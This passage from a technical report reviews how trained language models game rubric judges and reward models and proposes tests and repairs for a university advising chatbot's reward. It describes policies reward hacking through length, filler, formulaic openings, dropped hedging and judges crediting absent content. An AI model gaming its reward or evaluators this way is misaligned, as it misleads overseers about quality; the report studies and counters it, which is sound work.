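
Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, ran this test before proposing a new way to train on rubrics. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two separate ways, once removing everything the criterion required but keeping the generic statements, and once removing generic statements but keeping the required content.

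| Judge | Points that survived deletion of the required content | Points that survived deletion of generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column is a control, because any edit to an answer may change the judge's verdict. Deleting the required content lowered the scores more than deleting generic text did, but only by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini's answers and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini's. Most of the awarded points therefore didn't depend on the content they were supposed to reward.

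In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it the point anyway.

The percentages depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed the content, since any hint it left behind could justify some of the surviving points. Even so, undeserved points can reverse what a model learns. Suppose four answers to one question score 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and training reinforces those above the average of 0.45. If 0.2 of the first answer's score is undeserved, its correct score is 0.3, which is below the correct average of 0.4, so training reinforces an answer it should discourage.

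A score that passes the deletion test depends on the right passage, but that passage may still be false or useless. In AURA, deleting "in October" removes the credit for mentioning a time, as it should, but mentioning the time of the student's lunch would earn the same credit.

### Comparing with an outcome outside the score

To find out whether replies are useful, a designer has to check whether they help somebody predict or decide something. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tried this with 46 adults. In interviews lasting about an hour, an AI interviewer asked each person ten questions about subjects such as values, fears and relationships, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling, and GPT-5 tried to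 predict their answers.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 0.395 |
| Summary of the interview | 0.388 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. The full interview scored 0.008 higher than no information, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.041, so a gain of more than about four percentage points is unlikely. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-ups, accuracy was only slightly higher with the adaptive questions (0.402) than with the fixed ones (0.394).

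The obvious explanation is that the interviews lacked the necessary information. Claude Opus 5.5 examined GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice questions, and in 85% of cases it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the others. Because seeing the right answer could bias this judgement, Claude also read the interviews without any answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence for 52% of person-question pairs. In those pairs, the option favoured by the evidence matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.

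GPT-5 might also have failed to use evidence that was there. Claude attributed only 15% of the errors to this, and a GPT-6-family model that repeated the audit put the share even lower. DeepSeek-V4 Pro did no better than GPT-5 at using the interviews, scoring 0.357 with them and 0.372 without. But the auditors were language models too, and if language models generally miss subtle connections between someone's life story and their choices, the auditors would have reported that the evidence was absent. Experienced human interviewers could settle this by reading the same transcripts.

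The dilemmas may also have been a poor target for prediction. Ten of them formed five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different ways, and people took the same side in only 32.6% of cases. Some options had no counterpart in the other question, which exaggerates the inconsistency. But if small changes in a question alter people's answers this much, no interview could predict them reliably. Asking the same people the same questions again a few weeks later would show how stable their answers are.

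The interviews did contain information about personality. With the adaptive follow-ups added, GPT-5 could name the self-reported Myers-Briggs type of 25 of the 46 people within two guesses, up from 15. This estimate is imprecise, but it fits the definition of informativeness used from the start, which depends on a purpose. The evidence best supports the conclusion that these interviews contained little information about these particular choices, although the unstable answers could have hidden a small benefit.

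Longer transcripts contained relevant evidence for more of the dilemmas (rank correlation 0.51), but length was almost unrelated to prediction accuracy (0.07). A reward for length, or even for the number of relevant remarks, could therefore have gone up without the predictions becoming more accurate.

A survey can use a simpler outcome, such as whether a small language model can answer factual questions from a reply. Fan and Yoon gave a small model a response and asked it multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. For training, they kept only questions the model got wrong without the response. An advising office could do the same with questions about what went wrong, when it happened and what it led to. This measures whether the facts can be recovered from a reply, but not whether they are true or new to the office.

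### Following a second measure during training

A score can pass every test on existing replies and still fail when a policy learns to raise it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that the average B grows during training. Nobody can observe B directly, so the designer needs a second measure that the policy isn't trained on.

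In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, two judges graded its answers to health questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was used only for grading. The scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. When the researchers trained on science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

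A judge that always scored ten points too high would shift its whole curve upwards, but this couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls. The point where the curves diverge therefore matters much more than the size of the gap at the start. This divergence can't be detected from the reward alone. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the reward was still at or near its highest at the end, well after performance on HealthBench had peaked.

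A stronger training judge doesn't remove the need for this check. Fan and Yoon trained with the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and the reward still rose while scores from three stronger models declined.

If the second measure's errors also change as the policy changes, it may fall when quality hasn't, or keep rising when quality has dropped. A judge that uses the same rubric as the reward will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same judges reversed their preference when they didn't use the rubric. The second measure should therefore use different criteria from the reward, as well as a different model.

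### Replacing simulated users with real ones

Simulated users make these tests affordable to repeat throughout training, but they are probably easier to deal with than real people. On the paired dilemmas, people took the same side 32.6% of the time. GPT-5 predicted that they would do so 48.3% of the time when given the full interview and 60.0% when given no information. In the 31 cases where Claude classified GPT-5's error as misreading the right evidence, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules, preserve harmony and honour every obligation, but the real participants often chose to walk away or do whatever was practical.

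This evidence about simulated conversations is indirect, because GPT-5 chose from listed answers, but it suggests that simulated students would reply more consistently and cooperatively than real ones. AURA's simulated students did score much higher than the real students who had used the earlier chatbot.

Simulation is still good at finding problems. If a policy learns to raise its reward by getting empty replies from simulated students, the designer can fix the reward before real students use the system. Even if no such problem appears, real students may react differently. They can get bored, give one-word answers or close the window, and a simulation will reproduce this only if somebody builds it in. An improvement found in simulation therefore needs to be tested on real students in a randomised comparison.

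### A test plan for a survey chatbot

Suppose the university wants to train its chatbot across many conversations about academic advising. The plan below puts the tests in order. The sizes and pass marks are suggestions. Except in the stopping rule for training, the sizes are meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Test | Material | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| Extremes | Empty replies, and 20 ideal replies from advising staff | Empty replies score near the minimum and ideal ones near the maximum |
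| Length | 200 old replies, which two staff members rate for information | Among replies of similar length, the score still rises with the ratings |
| Filler | Three versions of each of 200 replies, with about ten extra words that repeat the reply, go off topic or add a relevant fact | Each kind of filler raises the score by less than a tenth as much as the fact does |
| Deletion | The 200 replies with the added fact, and a control that loses only generic words | At most 10% of the points for the fact survive its deletion, and at least 95% survive in the control |
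| Training | 200 simulated conversations after every 20 training steps | The stopping rule below finds a version better than the original |
| Real students | 250 students with the trained chatbot and 250 with the old one | Staff who don't know which chatbot asked the questions find the trained one's conversations more informative |

The test of extremes comes from Lin's exam study, where judges gave the empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers an average of 99%. LSDE would fail this test because an impersonal, factual reply can't score above 0.45. It would also fail the filler test, because ten neutral words of filler add 0.07 to a short reply's score, nearly half the 0.15 that it gains from ten words stating when something happened.

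The filler is only ten words long, the same length as the median reply in Tang and Shang's data, because students rarely write the long answers used in studies of AI judges. Staff add the facts themselves because few of the old replies contain specific details. Two people should check every edit.

With 200 rated replies, the university can detect a correlation as small as about 0.2 between score and information after allowing for length. If the scorer is an AI judge that compares replies, the university can detect a preference for length as small as about 0.2 on Soumik's scale with 200 pairs, but with 50 pairs it can reliably detect only a preference of about 0.4 or more. Choosing between two versions of a judge takes more data, and Soumik estimates that 400 comparisons are enough to detect a difference in accuracy of four to five percentage points.

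During training, a separate model reads only the conversation and answers four questions: what went wrong, when, what it led to and what would have helped. The second measure is the share it answers correctly. Staff give each simulated student a story that contains the answers. Training stops when the measure is at least two standard errors below its best value in two consecutive checks, even if the reward is still rising. If results vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3, that means a drop of about six percentage points. The university then returns to the version with the best value and tests it on 200 new simulated conversations, because the best of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

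For the final comparison, about 175 students per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations if the ratings were perfectly reliable. With a more realistic reliability of 0.7, the university needs about 250 per group. AURA's evaluation had 20 conversations per system, which could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, even if every conversation had come from a different person.

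The university should fix the number of students in advance and include everyone who starts, rating those who leave early on whatever they wrote. It should look at the results before the end only to check for harm. It should stop the trial if, after 125 students per group, the share who have abandoned the trained chatbot is at least 15 percentage points higher than the share who have abandoned the old one.

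## Repairing a score that rewards length or surface richness

A designer whose score fails these tests can change the formula, correct the model that produces the score, or adjust the reward during training. A hand-built formula is the easiest to repair, because the designer can work out on paper how each change affects particular replies.

### Changing the formula

LSDE gives 0.32 to reply A, the ten-word report about the broken library lift, and 0.73 to reply B, the 33 words of praise with no details. Deleting the length term would still leave B with more than twice A's score. Longer replies also tend to contain more pronouns and emotional words, which would still earn points.

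Two rules from other designs do rank A first. One, from Xiao and colleagues, multiplies relevance, clarity and specificity. The other is the legal questioning system's brevity term, which is minus the logarithm of the word count.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| LSDE | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| LSDE without the length term | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Relevance × clarity × specificity | 4 or 8 | 0 |
| −log(number of words) | −2.3 | −3.5 |

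A gets 2 for both relevance and clarity, and coders could reasonably give it 1 or 2 for specificity. B gets 0 for specificity, and its other scores can't make up for that.

The brevity rule puts A first only because A is shorter. It would give "Fine." a score of 0 and rank it above both replies. It would also take 0.22 points from A for the words "since Monday", which let the facilities office know how long the lift has been out.

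Multiplying causes a different problem. Most replies in the old data that Tang and Shang used contain none of the details LSDE looks for, so a product that included LSDE's specificity measure would give them all 0, and the chatbot could learn very little from most conversations. "I'm too ashamed to ask for help" would probably get 0 as well, although a university would want to hear it. Each factor must also be something that every good reply needs. Multiplying LSDE's own four parts would give A 0 too, because A has no first-person pronouns or emotional wording.

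One compromise is to multiply the LSDE total by 0.2 + 0.8 × specificity, so that a reply without details keeps a fifth of its score. A then gets 0.32 and B gets 0.15. But if the student adds "since Monday" to the praise in B, the reply earns credit for one kind of detail and its score rises to 0.38, again higher than A's. The formula rewards detail without distinguishing useful details from token ones.

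### Taking length out of a reward model

A reward model has no such formula to edit, because it learned its preference for length from people's choices. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed penalty for each word or token:

R′ = R − αn

Here n is the answer's length and α is the penalty. This works only if the model's bonus for length is the same at every length. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores rose steadily with length among short answers, more slowly among medium ones and erratically among long ones. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per word up to 200 words and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per word cancels the bonus for answers of up to 200 words, but a 300-word answer gains 2 points and loses 3.

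An early alternative, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), builds the correction into the reward model. The model gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and learns to predict people's choices from the sum of the two. Extra terms in the training loss tie the length score closely to the answer's actual length and keep the quality score uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length score and train the chatbot on the quality score alone.

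The correlation between the reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared chatbots trained with *ODIN* to ones trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, and preferred the *ODIN* versions when answers were about equally long.

Zhao and colleagues allow for a curved relationship between length and reward. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model that predicts the reward from length alone, and then retrain the reward model so that its scores don't correlate with that prediction. The table shows accuracy separately for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The last column, calculated for this report, weights both kinds of pair equally.

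| Test data | Reward model | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*'s | Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| *ODIN*'s | *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' | Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' | *ODIN* | 78.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' | Zhao and colleagues' | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.3% |

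Although *ODIN*'s score had almost no correlation with length, it still matched people's choices less than half the time when they had chosen the shorter answer. This is probably because the researchers measured the correlation across answers to many different questions, while people were choosing between two answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues make this criticism of earlier length corrections in general.

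The newer method nearly closed the gap by making fewer mistakes when the shorter answer was better and more when the longer one was. Its average accuracy was the same as the ordinary model's, so it didn't get better at recognising quality. The change is still useful, because a policy can easily exploit a mistake that consistently favours long answers. Zhao and colleagues report that chatbots trained with the corrected model were less wordy, and that their win rate improved after an adjustment for the AI judge's preference for length.

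Some people do want longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate effect of length on people's preferences.

### Correcting the score afterwards, or the training pairs

Developers can also correct a reward model after training, without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length among answers of similar length, then subtracts the part of the reward that length predicts. The method can handle a nonlinear relationship between length and reward. However, it subtracts that part even when longer answers deserved their higher scores.

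Better training pairs can separate the two cases. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, make two kinds:

- **Same content, different length.** Suppose a reward model prefers a 90-word answer to a 30-word one. The researchers have several 30-word versions of the longer answer written, and an automatic classifier checks that they keep its meaning. If the model switches to the other answer in more than half of the comparisons, they conclude that length had decided its original choice. They then add the shortened answer to the training data, marked as the worse of the two.
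- **Same length, different content.** They replace some of an answer's details with weaker material of about the same length, and train the model to prefer the original.

Kim and colleagues report that this reduced the reward model's length bias and led to more concise, content-focused answers. The main risk is in the first kind of pair, because the reward model, rather than a person, assigns the new label. If shortening the answer removed something useful and the classifier missed it, the model learns to reject a better answer.

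The second kind is particularly relevant to a score for informativeness, because the replies in each pair differ only in their information. The university could make such pairs from its old replies, the same way it makes the filler and added-fact versions for its tests. It would need separate replies for training and testing.

### Corrections that move the problem

A policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a small Llama model. The researchers trained it on a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

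The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty rather than the training in general caused the changes.

A plausible explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words. "I'm not entirely sure, but" is about seven tokens long, so with λ = 8 it lowers the score by about 0.56 points. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models often give lower scores to correct answers that begin with a similar phrase, so the length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop it. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

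The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. A correction's success depends on how a policy answers after training on the corrected score, and the fixed set doesn't contain those answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected score, then checking the policies' answers for confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

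A correction can also go too far, as it did in the newer reward models that sometimes chose short wrong answers in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. A policy trained on such a model might learn to leave out steps a student needs.

Fein and colleagues' own repair works on biases in either direction. They take the model's internal representations of concise and wordy answers that are all correct, and calculate the average difference between the two groups. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. For each new answer, they remove the part of its representation h that lies along p before the model calculates the reward:

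h′ = h − (p·h)p

This significantly reduced the old model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones, without making the models less accurate. The method also reduced biases against hedging and towards answers in a particular position. It was much less effective against preferences for flattery and for a particular language model's style, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

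### Making criteria count together

With rubrics, much of the problem lies in adding up separate points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a reward that multiplies within groups of related criteria and adds across groups:

R = Σₖ Wₖ Πᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and qᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

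Grouping criteria reduces the reward for meeting one of them in isolation. In the late-registration rubric, the four pieces of secondary advice (the late fee, advisors, unpaid bills and waiting lists) are worth 2 points each. Suppose a model mentions each of them half the time, independently of the others. If it starts to mention the fee every time, its average score rises by 1 point when the criteria are scored separately. If they instead form a group that earns 8 points only when all four are met, the average rises by only 0.5. The same change is worth 2.9 points if the model already mentions each of the other three 90% of the time, so the reward for adding an item grows as the others appear more often.

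Grouping alone wouldn't help the student who has until five o'clock to register, though. Both answers are polite, but A otherwise gives only the deadline, while B gives all the secondary advice and omits the deadline. A can never score higher than B, no matter how a designer groups the six criteria, because B meets all of them except the deadline.

The researchers therefore add a *failure clause* to each group, which cancels that group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. In this example, a clause could cancel the points for secondary advice if the answer leaves out today's deadline. B would then lose 8 of its 9 points, and A would win.

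The table shows how different ways of combining the criteria affected the small medical model's appropriateness (its score on the doctors' criteria) and its coverage of the detailed criteria.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
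| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

In the simplest repair, shown in the last row, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score. This worked as well as using carefully constructed groups. In science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups with failure clauses recovered 7.5.

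None of these versions came close to the untrained model's appropriateness score. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model can earn more by covering more groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Training a model to imitate example answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered the model's scores on separate tests of medical exam questions and advanced science.

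### Removing criteria at random

The repairs so far keep the reward fixed during training, which gives a policy time to learn to exploit it. Yang and colleagues instead remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, a method they call *rubric dropout*. Within a step, all the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

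In the late-registration example, answer B always beats answer A under the full weighted sum. If training randomly keeps three of the six criteria, A wins whenever the deadline is one of them, which is half the time. B still scores higher on average, so dropout weakens the incentive to write B but doesn't reverse it.

The table shows how dropout changed the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge kept out of training, gave their eight-billion-parameter model.

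| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout and 21.5 points without it. A developer who watches a second measure and stops training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout in medicine and about two points in science. Each result comes from a single training run, and the gains varied among smaller models. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

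Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping criteria with similar wording and keeping or dropping each group as a whole.

### Adapting the rubric to the policy's mistakes

Dropout still relies on the judge to give points correctly, and deletion tests show that judges often give credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon address this in MetaRubric by having the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion:

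- whether the answer satisfies the criterion
- whether the required information or action is in the answer
- whether the available evidence supports it

The answer's score is the lowest of the three. If a rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the model never asks, a judge may wrongly give 1 for satisfaction, but the answer still scores 0 if the judge gives 0 for content. This helps only if the judge answers the narrower question about content more reliably than the one about satisfaction.

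After each stage of training, MetaRubric also changes each criterion's weight from ω to ωe^τ. The adjustment τ rises for kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and falls for the others. Limits on τ prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. Reweighting doesn't always help, however. Yang and colleagues tried another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ most, and it scored lower than leaving the weights unchanged.

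MetaRubric can also reword vague criteria. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the judge then agrees more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and a separate check confirms that the requirement has not changed.

The clearest test used medical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge. GRPO is the ordinary training method, and the next column shows the best of three alternative algorithms.

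| Model | GRPO | Best alternative algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric improved on GRPO by 6 to 20 points, but changing the algorithm alone gave most of that gain. The remaining lead of 0.2 to 1.8 points is too small to rely on, because Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

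They also trained a new model using MetaRubric's final rubric from the start. It scored 9.04 on a set of difficult health questions, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for GRPO. A rubric that suits the mistakes a policy makes late in training may therefore be a poor one to begin with, although this result also comes from a single run.

### Writing penalties as new tricks appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a reward model and add a list of penalties that changes during training. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

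r = R − λ Σⱼ hⱼ

where R is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if the answer shows bad habit j and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward wrongly, and can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list. When none of the sampled answers trigger a penalty any more, Dynalize removes it.

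The researchers trained a model to write a counsellor's next message to a patient, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, in which one language model plays the patient and another grades the conversation from 1 to 6 on five qualities.

| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
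| Best MindEval score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval score, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Natural, varied communication | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average of the other four qualities | 3.60 | 3.89 |

Training on the reward model alone raised the reward but made the counselling worse. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty applied to that opening. Other penalties targeted replies that asked several questions at once, or that spent three or more sentences restating the patient's words before asking anything. When one patient said that irritation had taken over, the model trained without penalties gave a long recap and three techniques to try, while the Dynalize version asked what had happened.

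About half of the improvement comes from the grade for natural communication, which is lower for repetitive, formulaic replies. Dynalize penalises many of the same habits, so a large gain on that grade is unsurprising. The other four qualities improved by 0.29 points on average, which suggests that the benefit went beyond style. Two other AI judges also gave Dynalize higher scores, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training. The evaluation involved no human judges or real patients.

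Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point difference, but Dynalize still reached a higher peak.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, each comparing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with one that did. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and the policy again raised its reward, mostly through new tricks, while the counselling got worse. Training on whole conversations with a simulated patient didn't prevent the problem either.

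A habit that adds more than 0.5 points to the reward model's score still produces a net gain after a single penalty. Dynalize also can't act on a habit until it appears in several of the sampled answers, so a rare but harmful one could go undetected.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying parts of a formula | Qualities that every good reply must have | Many replies may score 0 | Token details and false ones |
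| Length penalty | A penalty per word | Some lengths lose too much or too little | The right length for each question |
| Reward model that ignores length | Human preferences and a new round of training | One or two points of accuracy in the tests above | Other biases |
| Removing a length direction | Short and long answers with the same content, and access to the model's internals | Little extra work | Flattery and other complex biases |
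| Rewritten training pairs | Careful edits and checks of their meaning | Writing the pairs and retraining | Tricks that the pairs don't cover |
| Grouped criteria | A sensible grouping for every rubric | Preparing the groups once | Long answers that cover many groups |
| Rubric dropout | A rubric with plenty of criteria | No extra judging | A slower decline, and anything the rubric omits |
| MetaRubric | Strong reference judges and answers set aside for checking | More judging and repeated revisions | Whether it beats better training algorithms |
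| Dynalize | A strong model to find bad habits | A judge's check on every answer | New habits until they become common |

Most of these methods score the system's own answers, so they don't transfer directly to a survey chatbot that learns from students' replies. Dynalize's penalties are the easiest to adapt, because a designer can apply them to the chatbot's questions. For example, AURA could lose 0.2 points whenever it asks a student to repeat something. This penalty would outweigh the roughly 0.14 points that LSDE adds when a student writes the complaint about cancelled meetings twice. The designer would also have to repair LSDE, because it would still score reply B higher than reply A.
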